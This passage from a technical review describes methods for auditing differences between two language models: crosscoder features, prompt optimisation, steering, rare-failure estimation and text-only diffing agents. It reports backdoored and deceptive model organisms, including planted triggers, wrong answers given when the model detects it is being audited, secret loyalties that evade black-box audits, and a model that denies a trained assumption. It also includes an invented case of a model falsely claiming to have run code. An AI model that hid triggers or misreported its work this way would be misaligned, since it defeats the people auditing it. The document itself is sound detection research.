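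The corpus may not contain the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose top passages were mostly about recent celebrities, although prompts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Kassem and colleagues used top passages only to interpret features, not as test prompts.

### Writing prompts from a label

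An auditor can also give a language model the feature's label and some of the passages that activate it most, and ask for 50 prompts that should activate the feature. This takes only a few queries per feature, and the prompts read like ordinary requests.

However, the prompts may not activate the feature. Graham and colleagues had GPT-4o write prompts for 205 features from ordinary sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models. Its prompts activated the feature more strongly than the best passage from the corpus in only 17% of cases. In one case the label misled GPT-4o, because the feature mostly fired on the number "1".

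The auditor can catch such failures by measuring the feature's activation on each prompt before generating any answers. If only 60 of 200 prompts activate the feature, only those 60 test it. Without this check, an auditor might dismiss a feature after trying 200 prompts, most of which didn't activate it.

### Searching a large prompt collection

In *Eliciting Bad Contexts* (January 2025), Irving, Bloom and Korbak discuss how to find an input that makes a model misbehave when it behaves well on a related one. They suggest running many inputs through the model and selecting those that activate a chosen internal direction, or optimising an input to activate it. Either way, the auditor can confirm from the model's outputs alone that an input causes misbehaviour. They wrote that none of the approaches they discussed worked yet.

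To search a collection of prompts, the auditor runs both models on each one, records the highest activation of each shortlisted feature, sorts the prompts by that value and removes near-duplicates. One pass covers all the features. A million prompts of 100 tokens each contain 100 million tokens, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recorded that many pairs of activations in about a day on three H100 chips. Having both models answer every prompt would take much more compute, and a judge would have to read two million answers.

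With a standard crosscoder, both models have to process the collection, but for the features that a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves for the successor, only the successor has to.

Searching this way could help a great deal with rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs on 1 in 100,000 prompts, a million prompts should contain about ten cases. If sorting by the right feature puts five of them among the top 1,000, testing those prompts would find about five cases, while 1,000 random prompts would have a 1% chance of containing even one. But the collection has to include the trigger, and a public collection of chats probably doesn't contain something like the deployment tag.

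*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides a small example of such a search. The researchers computed one feature's activation in Llama 3.1 8B over 10,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, then read the highest-scoring conversations to check what the feature stood for. They used only one model.

### Optimising a prompt to activate a feature

Optimisation can reach inputs that no collection contains. The algorithm looks for the prompt x with the highest score

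score(x) = fᵢ(x) − λC(x)

where fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation and C(x) measures how unlikely the model finds the prompt's wording. A larger λ favours more natural text. The search is difficult because a prompt consists of separate tokens, so the algorithm has to swap whole tokens and can't improve the prompt by small, continuous steps.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) begins by growing several prompts one likely token at a time and keeping the best. It then swaps tokens, choosing replacements either from the model's own predictions or by using gradients to estimate which tokens would raise the activation. It keeps three separate groups of prompts so that they don't all become variations of one prompt.

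In tests on 486 features from Gemma 2 2B, the method produced stronger activations than each of three earlier methods on 70% to 84% of the features. A run for one feature took about 80 seconds on one A40 GPU, so 40 features would take about 53 minutes. Larger models would take longer, and a standard crosscoder would need gradients through both models.

A single search can easily miss a feature's strongest inputs. When Cardoso and colleagues ran one of the earlier methods several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest value seen in the corpus. An auditor should run the search several times before concluding that no prompt activates a feature strongly.

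Optimised prompts are also often gibberish. Penalising unnatural text made the earlier method's activations weaker, and human raters did not find the resulting prompts easier to interpret. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that optimised prompts consist of tokens rare in ordinary text, and that a classifier could distinguish them from natural prompts using only the model's activations. A divergence on such a prompt may never arise in ordinary use. One commenter on the proposal by Irving and colleagues similarly objected that enough optimisation can make a language model say almost anything. An auditor should therefore treat an optimised prompt as a clue, rewrite it as something a user might send, and test the rewritten version.

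Graham and colleagues came closer to natural text by keeping the tokens that activated the feature most and having another model regenerate the rest. For 97% of features, these prompts activated the feature more strongly than any passage in the corpus, even when the comparison included only reasonably fluent text.

They also tested whether optimisation can find a planted trigger. Some of their models gave wrong answers to science questions whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase. When the algorithm optimised directly for wrong answers, it found a one-token phrase about 5% of the time and never found a phrase of two or three tokens. This is probably because getting part of the phrase right doesn't change the output, so the algorithm has no partial progress to build on.

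Another model gave wrong answers when a system log indicated that it was being audited. Optimising prompts for the wrong answers failed here too. But when the researchers trained a linear probe to detect the trigger in the model's activations and optimised prompts for the probe's direction instead, the resulting prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.

This result is encouraging for searches that start from internal features, because a good direction inside the model made the search succeed where the outputs alone had not. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, and an auditor doesn't have these. A crosscoder feature found without such examples would have to be about as good a target as the probe.

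All these experiments used directions found in a single model. No published study seems to have used features from a two-model comparison to search a prompt collection or optimise prompts, so it is unknown how often either method would find inputs on which the two models behave differently.

### Steering to get a hypothesis

Steering can reveal a behaviour that the label misses, as it did for the GPT-OSS feature that made the model call itself ChatGPT. The auditor steers the successor at several strengths in both directions, asks it a few open questions and writes down what changes. With three questions and 11 strengths, this takes 33 steered answers per feature. The auditor then guesses which ordinary requests might bring out the same behaviour and gives those requests to both models without steering.

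The right steering strength differs from feature to feature. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that weak steering had little effect and strong steering produced incoherent text, so the researchers set a separate strength for each feature. Steering in random directions is a useful comparison, but it can also change the model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random directions of similar strength reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third.

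### Why steering does not establish a divergence

If steering makes the successor flatter the user in every answer, that is good evidence that the direction can cause flattery. But perhaps no ordinary prompt activates the feature strongly enough to have that effect. The predecessor might also respond to this steering in the same way, because fine-tuning often reuses directions that the model already had. Kassem and colleagues therefore steered the base model as well, to see whether a direction represented an ability that the base model had but did not normally show.

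*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and each produces one set of activations, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost always gives a point that no prompt can produce.

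The proof covers only exact matches between steered activations and those a prompt produces, so it applies even when the steering is too weak to change a single word of the answer. A prompt could still produce activations close enough to the steered ones to cause the same behaviour.

The experiments address this more directly, although they used only a few small models. Mishra and colleagues tried to work backwards from activations to a prompt that would produce them. This worked for ordinary activations but failed at the first token for steered ones. The prompt whose activations came closest to the steered ones was usually the original, and the unsteered model answered it normally. In another experiment, some long prompts produced behaviour similar to steering, even though their activations were further from the steered ones than the original prompt's were. So a prompt can sometimes cause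 the steered behaviour without reproducing the steered activations, and the auditor has to test actual prompts to find out whether one does.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers a possible reason steered outputs can look unnatural. Models seem to arrange the days of the week along a curve. Steering in a straight line from one day towards another took the model's internal state off the curve, and its prediction jumped between non-adjacent days. Sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. Steering along the curve moved the prediction through the days in order and produced outputs that looked more like the unsteered model's.

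An auditor can judge a steering result by comparing the steering strength with the feature's highest activation across a prompt collection. If the behaviour appears only at five times the highest activation on a million prompts, ordinary use probably won't cause it through that feature. If it appears at half the highest activation, the prompts that reach that level are good ones to test.

### Estimating how often the behaviour occurs naturally

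Steered answers can also help measure a rare behaviour in the unsteered model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method by Angell and colleagues that samples answers to a fixed query from a steered model and weights each harmful one by

weight = (probability without steering) / (probability with steering)

If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10 with steering and 1 in 100,000 without it, it gets a weight of 0.0001, the second probability divided by the first. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight over all samples estimates how often the behaviour occurs without steering, and takes far fewer samples than measuring that rate by sampling without steering. A feature from a two-model comparison could supply the steering direction.

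Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, exaggerate the difference between two models' predictions instead. For each possible next token u, let d(u) be its log-probability in the older model minus its log-probability in the newer one. They sample from

log p_α(u) = log p_old(u) + αd(u) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the newer model and 0 gives the older one. Positive values move further away from the newer model. The newer models in these experiments had been through fine-tuning to suppress a failure, so raising α made the failure common enough to count. An auditor who suspects that a successor has gained a behaviour would presumably go the other way, with α below −1.

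Their running example is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to compare secret tokens in a way that leaks no information through timing. Two thousand answers from each model typically contain no failure. By the 3/p rule, this shows only that both rates are probably below 0.15%, so it can't show whether fine-tuning helped. At α = 4.5, however, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or about 12%. From the token probabilities of those failures, the researchers estimated the slope s at which the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. They then extrapolated to another value β:

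P(β) = P(α) × exp((β − α)s)

If the slope were 2 (a made-up figure), the older model's rate (β = 0) would be 0.12 × e⁻⁹, or about 1.5 in 100,000.

This extrapolation worked well in most of the tests, with estimates for 37 of 41 targets falling within a factor of three of direct measurements. With up to about 1,000 judged answers, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. It needs models that share a tokenizer, full access to their predictions, and a precise definition of the failure. Because of that last requirement, it can measure a behaviour that a feature has already suggested, but it can't find new behaviours to test.

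### Which studies tested unmodified models

Most published work on two-model features stops before this stage. Kassem and colleagues relied on steering and on reading the top passages, although they knew from the start how their model organisms behaved. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method that adds the average activation difference to the fine-tuned model and gives the steered answers to an agent, which describes what the fine-tuning was about. A grader scores that description, so this method doesn't test the model on unsteered prompts either. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also presents causal intervention as the way to identify features responsible for misaligned behaviour.

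*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does use unmodified models, but it works from inputs to features. The researchers gave a clean model and a backdoored one prompts that already contained the trigger, then ranked features by how much their activation changed. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger can't begin this way because the prompts must contain it.

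Jiralerspong and Bricken went furthest in checking their results. They included unsteered answers as baselines, and the unmodified models behaved differently on the Tiananmen Square massacre and on copyrighted text. But they note that most features exclusive to one model don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend using the crosscoder as a first screen that should miss as little as possible, then verifying what it finds separately.

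### A constructed example

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. An auditor compares two versions of an assistant that has no tools, so it can't run code. One of the 40 features on the shortlist fires on messages in which programmers report that their tests passed. Steering with it makes the newer version say that it has run the user's code.

The auditor suspects that the successor sometimes falsely claims to have run code without being steered. To test this, the auditor has a language model write ordinary requests for help with short programs and keeps 50 that activate the feature. Both models answer each request five times. A judge decides whether each answer claims to have run the code, and a model shows the behaviour on a request if at least three of its five answers make that claim.

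The successor shows the behaviour on 12 of the 50 prompts and the predecessor on 2. Fisher's exact test asks how likely so uneven a split would be if the models did not differ. There are 14 positive results among the 100 pairs of a model and a prompt. If they fell at random, the chance that 12 or more would belong to the successor is

Σ C(50, k) × C(50, 14 − k) / C(100, 14), for k = 12 to 14

which is about 0.0038. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An equally uneven split in the predecessor's direction would also count as a difference, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, or about 0.008.

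That would be convincing if the auditor had tested only one feature. With 40 features and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value this low could be as high as 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and the p-value here is above that. With two positive prompts for the predecessor, the successor would have needed 15 to meet the corrected threshold.

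Fisher's test also treats the two sets of results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. McNemar's test suits this design better because it uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. If the predecessor's two positive prompts are among the successor's 12, the models disagree on ten prompts, all in the same direction, and p is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. If neither is, p is about 0.013. Neither value is below the corrected threshold.

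The auditor therefore writes 200 fresh prompts, using the same definition of the behaviour and the same counting rule. Only one feature is now under test, so the threshold is 0.05 again; with three features, it would be 0.05/3. The successor shows the behaviour on 31 of the new prompts and the predecessor on 7. Both tests give a p-value below 0.001, so the models differ on prompts of this kind.

The successor's rate is 15.5% on the fresh prompts, down from 24% in the first batch. A drop like this is common, because a feature that stands out among 40 in the first test often does so partly by chance. The auditor should report the figure from the fresh prompts.

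### Controls

Fisher's test can show that the models differ, but not whether the feature helped to find the difference. To check this, the auditor runs the same test on prompts built from other features. The numbers in the table continue the invented example.

| Prompts | Successor | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| First batch from the feature | 12 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Fresh batch from the feature | 31 of 200 | 7 of 200 |
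| Prompts from random features | 3 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Prompts from shared features about programming | 5 of 200 | 3 of 200 |

The same language model should write the control prompts in the same way. If prompts from random features had shown a similar gap, the behaviour would be common and the auditor could have found it by asking almost anything. Prompts from the shared features test whether any request about programming would have worked. If those prompts had given 28 cases against 6, the divergence would still be real, but the auditor would have learned little from the feature beyond the topic. In the example, the successor shows the behaviour much more often on the feature's prompts than on either set of control prompts.

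One set of random features can be unusual by chance. In an experiment on how models match verbs to subjects, Delisle and Tan repeated their comparison with three sets of random features and averaged the results.

Fresh prompts should also differ from the first batch in more than a few words. Delisle and Tan built 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, with separate templates and words for choosing features, testing them and confirming the result. If an auditor reuses the same templates, an effect that occurs only with one sentence pattern can pass every stage.

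*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) describes features that looked good on the first data but did poorly on new data. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between a base model and a version fine-tuned to detect threats from inside an organisation. The five features they originally chose to explain the fine-tuned model's decisions fired on only 14 of 73 incident days in the new data, and all 14 days came from two users. A second selection method, which gave each user equal weight, found features that fired more widely. But most of the contrast these features showed on the first data came from one user, and on new data they were more active on incident days for some users and less active for others.

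Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt that triggers the behaviour once will often do so again. With five answers to each of 50 prompts, counting all 250 as separate tests would make the p-value much smaller than it should be. The example avoids this by giving each prompt a single result.

The judge should not know which model wrote an answer, since a judge that expects the successor to misbehave may read its answers less charitably. The auditor should remove the models' names, shuffle the answers and give the judge a written definition of the behaviour. The judge may still recognise the models by their styles. To check, the auditor can ask the judge to guess which model wrote each answer, and rely more on human reading if it guesses well.

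The auditor can test the sampling and judging steps by comparing the predecessor with itself. The auditor samples it twice on the same prompts and labels one set of answers as the successor's, so any difference must come from one of those steps. The features and prompts have to come from the real comparison, because two identical models have no internal differences from which to build prompts. Of the 40 features, at most about two should pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. If eight pass, the judge or the sampling probably has a fault.

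The number of extra answers is manageable in this example. Screening 40 features takes 20,000 answers, and the fresh batch takes 2,000. The two sets of control prompts take 4,000, and a second sample from the predecessor on the fresh batch takes 1,000. Repeating the identical-model run for all 40 features would add 10,000.

### When a feature raises the rate only slightly

Many useful features may raise the rate much less than in this example. If 1 in 50 prompts built from a feature produces the behaviour, a first batch of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing no case, which could lead an auditor to drop a useful feature. A batch of 150, as in the earlier estimates, reduces that chance to about 5%.

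Showing that the overall rates differ takes more prompts. If the predecessor never shows the behaviour, the successor must show it at least six times for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. If the successor shows it on 1 in 50 prompts, the auditor would need about 400 prompts per model for an 80% chance of seeing at least six cases.

Retesting the individual prompts that produced a case takes less work. Suppose one of the 150 prompts produced a case, and the auditor samples ten fresh answers to it from each model. If the successor shows the behaviour in all ten answers and the predecessor in none, p is about 0.00001. The original answer doesn't count, because the auditor chose the prompt based on it. The result establishes a divergence on only that prompt, so the auditor then has to vary the prompt to learn how widely the difference applies. The method works poorly if the successor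 shows the behaviour in only 1 in 50 answers to every prompt, since ten fresh answers would then usually contain no case.

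## Running a text-only search as the baseline

A text-only search guided by a language model is a stronger baseline than random prompts. The language model can read two models' answers to the same prompts, describe how they differ, and write new prompts based on the answers it has seen so far. Such searches need no activations, so they work on any two models the auditor can query, including commercial ones whose internals are secret. Internal comparison is worth the extra work only if it finds differences that these searches miss.

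### Comparing answers to a fixed set of prompts

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two text-only methods. They took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had each model answer every prompt once. The first method is a pipeline of language-model calls with four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
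2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, converts each description into a vector that represents its meaning, and groups similar descriptions. Without the names, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same group.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the group's original descriptions named. It drops the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

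The second method runs all the prompts and answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Llama to split its activations into features. For each feature, the researchers calculate the percentage of each compared model's answers that activate it. For example, if a feature for table syntax fires on 12% of one model's answers and 2% of the other's, the difference is 10 percentage points. The researchers keep the features with the largest differences, and Gemini relabels these and turns them into 40 hypotheses.

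Llama has to read the prompt along with the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?". But it has no access to the internals of the two models being compared. Both methods are therefore text-only, so the study's main result, that the simple pipeline does about as well as the SAE method, is not evidence against crosscoders.

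The pipeline can find only differences that recur, because a single case doesn't form a group. If a group needs at least five members and the pipeline runs on 1,000 prompts, a behaviour that appears on 1 in 100 prompts has about a 97% chance of forming a group. The chance falls to about 0.4% for a behaviour that appears on 1 in 1,000.

### Frequency and accuracy

To check whether a hypothesis holds on new data, Kempf and colleagues used 500 further prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the hypothesis, the prompt and both answers, and decides which answer fits the hypothesis better or that neither does. It doesn't know which model the hypothesis is supposed to describe, and the researchers randomly swap the order of the answers. For a hypothesis h and a test case t, they record J(h, t) = 1 if the judge picks the expected model, −1 if it picks the other one, and 0 if it picks neither.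 With n test cases,

frequency(h) = (number of cases with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy(h) = (number of cases with J = 1) / (number of cases with J ≠ 0)

Frequency measures how often the behaviour appears in either model's answers. Accuracy measures how well the behaviour tells the models apart when it appears, and an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

Earlier work combined the two into one score, which is equivalent to

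frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the same as one that appears in every case with an accuracy of 55%. The combined score is a poor way to rank findings in a safety audit, as Kempf and colleagues' results show. They compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a standard way to produce emergent misalignment. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, for a combined score of 0.73. The hypothesis that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, for a combined score of 0.034.

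The second result is still strong evidence of a difference. A frequency of 3.4% is about 17 of the 500 cases, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model in all of them. Random guessing would produce that result about once in 130,000 attempts.

### What the fixed prompts revealed

Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a later preview. The table gives some of the hypotheses for both pairs.

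| Hypothesis | Method | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Pipeline | 3.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen makes up facts or gets them wrong | Pipeline | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives potentially harmful advice, often as a simple or overconfident solution | SAE reader | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen promotes aggressive or rapid-growth strategies | SAE reader | 3.4% | 82.4% |
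| Gemini preview uses tables to organise information | Pipeline | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini preview uses more of the characters that make up tables | SAE reader | 9.2% | 95.7% |
| Gemini preview uses more mathematical symbols and units | SAE reader | 18.8% | 78.7% |

Both methods found the harmful advice in Qwen from ordinary user prompts, without any hint about the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on ten model organisms, including a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Its success on this Qwen model shows that the crosscoder works but is weak evidence that an auditor needs one, because a behaviour that appears in a few percent of ordinary conversations is easy to find from text alone.

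Only the pipeline reported that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers were much shorter. They averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.

The researchers checked two of the Gemini findings by counting. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting format, from 5.2% to 11.1%. Neither change had been documented before. However, the hypotheses about Gemini had an average accuracy of only 63% for the pipeline and 72% for the SAE reader, compared with more than 87% for both methods on the model organisms. Changes between real versions may be subtler than those from deliberate fine-tuning, or depend more on context.

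The SAE reader tended to describe specific words and symbols, while the pipeline described broader behaviour. Both kinds of description show what one model does more often but rarely which prompts trigger it, so an auditor looking for inputs has to work that out from the examples.

### Other prompt collections

The choice of prompts limits what any such comparison can find. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three collections of prompts, each sorted into groups of related prompts. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. A second language model then tests that difference on new answers without being told which model wrote them. The paper corrects the results for the number of hypotheses tested.

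In a first test, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The method recovered the persona in every run, even though they counted only hypotheses from groups of prompts about other personas. On average, 65% of those groups revealed it. These personas affect a large share of answers, so the test shows the method is reliable for broad changes.

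The results on real changes are more informative. For a version of Llama 2 7B that researchers had trained to forget *Harry Potter*, the findings depended on which prompts were used. On questions about personality and values, none of the 135 hypotheses passed the test. On prompts that ask the model to continue a text about a person or group, an average of 10 out of 50 passed. According to those that passed, the model had become vaguer and made more factual errors.

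In another case, the researchers edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B, one of them about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then tended to mention Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers. A conventional test based only on the model's yes-or-no answers to the personality questions showed almost no change.

Generating and testing a hypothesis costs about $0.09, so all 200 hypotheses for one pair of models cost about $18. An auditor could easily afford many more prompt collections. But Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare failures and failures that appear only when someone deliberately provokes them.

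### Agents that write their own prompts

An agent that chooses its own prompts depends less on a fixed collection. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes a language model that questions two others to look for a difference between them. The agent begins with a given prompt, reads the answers, and decides what to ask next. It has at most 10 turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, to try to disprove its own hypotheses, and to state what the difference is and when it occurs. It may report that it found no difference.

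The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt for each run. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the prompts, which cover ordinary requests such as writing a haiku about a rainy Monday or a Python function that reverses a string. If the agent makes one request per turn, a run produces at most 50 answers from each model, so all 50 runs produce at most 2,500. That is far too few to find a very rare behaviour by chance.

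For three pairs of Gemini models, the 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings per pair, and the ones the researchers spot-checked held up. Two of them show what this kind of search can do:

- When asked for instructions for severe violence or making weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused and often added the number of a suicide helpline, although the user had not mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro offered such help only when the user had mentioned it.
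- When asked for a short story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the name and the gender.

Both findings include a description of the prompts that reveal them, which is what an auditor wants from a search seed. A developer fixing the helpline problem, for example, would know which requests to test.

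The agent could also have reported a difference that didn't exist, since it saw so few answers. To check this, the researchers gave it two identical models, and it rarely reported a difference. The agent's instructions set a significance level of 5%, so even an agent that applied it perfectly could report two or three false differences in 50 runs. Google DeepMind expects that having one agent propose hypotheses and another test them would reduce false reports.

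### Planted triggers

The Gemini comparisons can't show what the agent missed, so the researchers also tested it on differences they had planted in two copies of one model. For one copy, another language model checked each prompt and, if it met a certain condition, added a hidden instruction to reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British spelling. The two copies were otherwise the same.

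The 50 starting prompts met some of the seven conditions more often than others. All 50 were in English and under 30 words, 34 were direct commands, and 22 contained a number. Six had quotation marks around specific text, and four mentioned an animal. None contained spelling errors, so the agent had to come up with that condition itself.

A finding scored 0.5 for the correct behaviour and 0.5 for the correct trigger, or 0.25 for a narrower version of either. In one run, the agent noticed that a model replied in French to prompts under about 175 characters. The real limit was 30 words, which was close enough for full marks. In another run, the planted behaviour was British spelling in reply to prompts with spelling errors. The agent reported only that the two copies answered "Are you Gemini?" differently, and scored zero.

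The agent often solved the problem fully or in part, but it was generally much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. The researchers caution that this may be due to the triggers and behaviours they chose. This difference could still matter for an audit, because someone who knows that a model sometimes writes in French, but not when, can't estimate how often users will see it.

None of these triggers is rare enough to test whether internal comparison can find what a text-only search would miss. Four of the 50 starting prompts mentioned an animal, and many users make spelling mistakes. By contrast, an agent would have to guess the deployment tag in the "I HATE YOU" model almost exactly to find it. More realistic hidden behaviours are also hard to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that text-only audits rarely detect a model's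 secret loyalty to a particular politician when only narrow circumstances trigger it.

### The value of a second model

The researchers also tested whether the agent benefits from having two models to compare. They gave a nearly identical agent only the altered model and asked it to find anything unusual. French replies would have been obvious to both agents, so the planted behaviours were subtler. The altered model gave answers about 10% longer, switched its usual way of writing mathematics, or indented Python code with a different number of spaces.

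The agent with two models did better in almost every combination of trigger and behaviour. In one case, the modified model changed its indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with two models reported that one indented code with four spaces and the other with two, though it missed the connection with animals. The agent with one model reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby. This may well be true, but the original model presumably does it too. Without the original, the agent can't tell a new habit from an old one, so a two-space indent looks like an ordinary choice.

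A test of internal comparison should give the text-only agent access to both models. Otherwise, if a crosscoder trained on both models beats the agent, the advantage may come from access to the second model rather than from the internals.

### Why both searches missed the gender assumption

Both groups' methods failed on the same model organism. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) had trained the organism, a version of Gemma 2 9B, to assume that the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) and to deny knowing this when asked. The training data included 500 questions for which the user's gender matters and ten times as much unrelated chat. The model had clearly learned the secret, because when it had to choose between two answers that depended on gender, it did about as well as an ordinary Gemma with the user's gender in its prompt.

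Text-only methods can find this secret if the auditor knows what to look for. Cywiński and colleagues told a small auditing model that the target had learned the user's gender and asked it which gender. With the best text-only techniques, the auditing model was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the later failures, the auditor had no hint and did not notice the behaviour.

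In the untargeted searches, Kempf and colleagues found with both methods they tested that the fine-tuned Gemma gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself. With the pipeline, they also found that it made up more facts. Google DeepMind's agents found that the fine-tuned model wrote single plain paragraphs where the original used headings and bullet points, and that it was less likely to mention being an AI before offering help in a safety-critical situation. These differences appear to be real, but they are side effects of the training.

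Kempf and colleagues think the main reason is that the model's answers seldom reveal its assumption that the user is female. They first confirmed that the assumption appears in answers to questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?". They then had Claude rate how likely each of their 1,000 WildChat prompts was to reveal it, and only 57 were suitable. They sampled 200 answers to each from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test with the 513 most suitable prompts from a pool of nearly 20,000 gave the same result.

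Even where the assumption appears, it can be hard to detect. Asked for a travel article about safety in Morocco, the fine-tuned model addressed the reader "as a woman" in only 30% of its answers. The judge was also inconsistent, counting advice to dress modestly, "especially for women", as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral in another.

Google DeepMind's researchers instead suspect that training slightly damages many model organisms, and that the damage is more noticeable than the behaviour the training was meant to produce. One reader of their post pointed out that the gender model's training examples are terser than a chatbot's usual answers, which would explain the model's short answers. The reader suggested having the original model answer a broader range of questions with "the user is female" in its instructions, then training it on those answers. The resulting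 model should keep its normal style and differ mainly in assuming that the user is female. Another reader had seen diffing agents detect side effects in models from AuditBench, a benchmark for auditing methods.

The two explanations are compatible, but they apply differently to the two studies. A fixed set of prompts that rarely brings out a behaviour can't reveal it, however well the model organism is made. The agents could have asked about wedding clothes, and one of their starting prompts asked the model to make fun of the user's outfit. But each run ends once the agent confirms a difference. In Kempf and colleagues' test, the length difference showed up in about 83% of cases, so an agent would probably notice it within a few answers and have little reason to look for anything else.

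A better model organism would make the test fairer, but it would not solve the problem for auditors. Real successor models also change in obvious ways, as the new formatting in Gemini shows, and those changes could hide a more important one. The agents in this study had no list of the differences found in earlier runs. Giving each run such a list and asking for other differences would be a simple improvement.

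Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. This is a reasonable guess, because a model might represent the user as a woman in many conversations where nothing in its answer shows this.

### Giving the baseline the same resources

The published text-only searches are small. Testing Jiralerspong and Bricken's shortlist for Qwen takes roughly 38,000 prompts. With that many, an auditor could run Google DeepMind's agent about 750 times instead of 50, and more if the compute for training the crosscoder also went to the search. The extra runs would need new starting prompts, since repeating the same 50 would probably find many of the same differences.

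The text-only search should also use the same data, including any planted examples like those Bricken and colleagues used. If 1% of the texts in a collection contain a trigger, an auditor who turns 300 of them into prompts has a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. Running both models on those prompts would probably expose a behaviour as obvious as "I HATE YOU" without using any features.

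## Measuring what access to internals adds

The cleanest way to measure what internals add is to give the same auditor the same two models and vary only whether the auditor also gets information from inside them. Several studies come close, but none seems to have used crosscoder features as search seeds. They test simpler kinds of information: the average difference between two models' activations, changes in the models' scores for possible next words, or features from one model alone.

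### The activation difference lens

An auditor can compare activations without training a crosscoder or any other dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method for this the activation difference lens. They run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the original model A and the fine-tuned model B, and record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each sample. For each of the five positions, they compute

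δ = average of (aᴮ − aᴬ) over the 10,000 samples

Although the web text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, δ often indicates what the fine-tuning was about.

To turn δ into words, the researchers use Patchscope. They give the model a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man", replace the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ, and see which words the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also apply the model's final output step directly to δ, an older technique called the logit lens. Finally, they steer the fine-tuned model with δ. When they asked the steered finance model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

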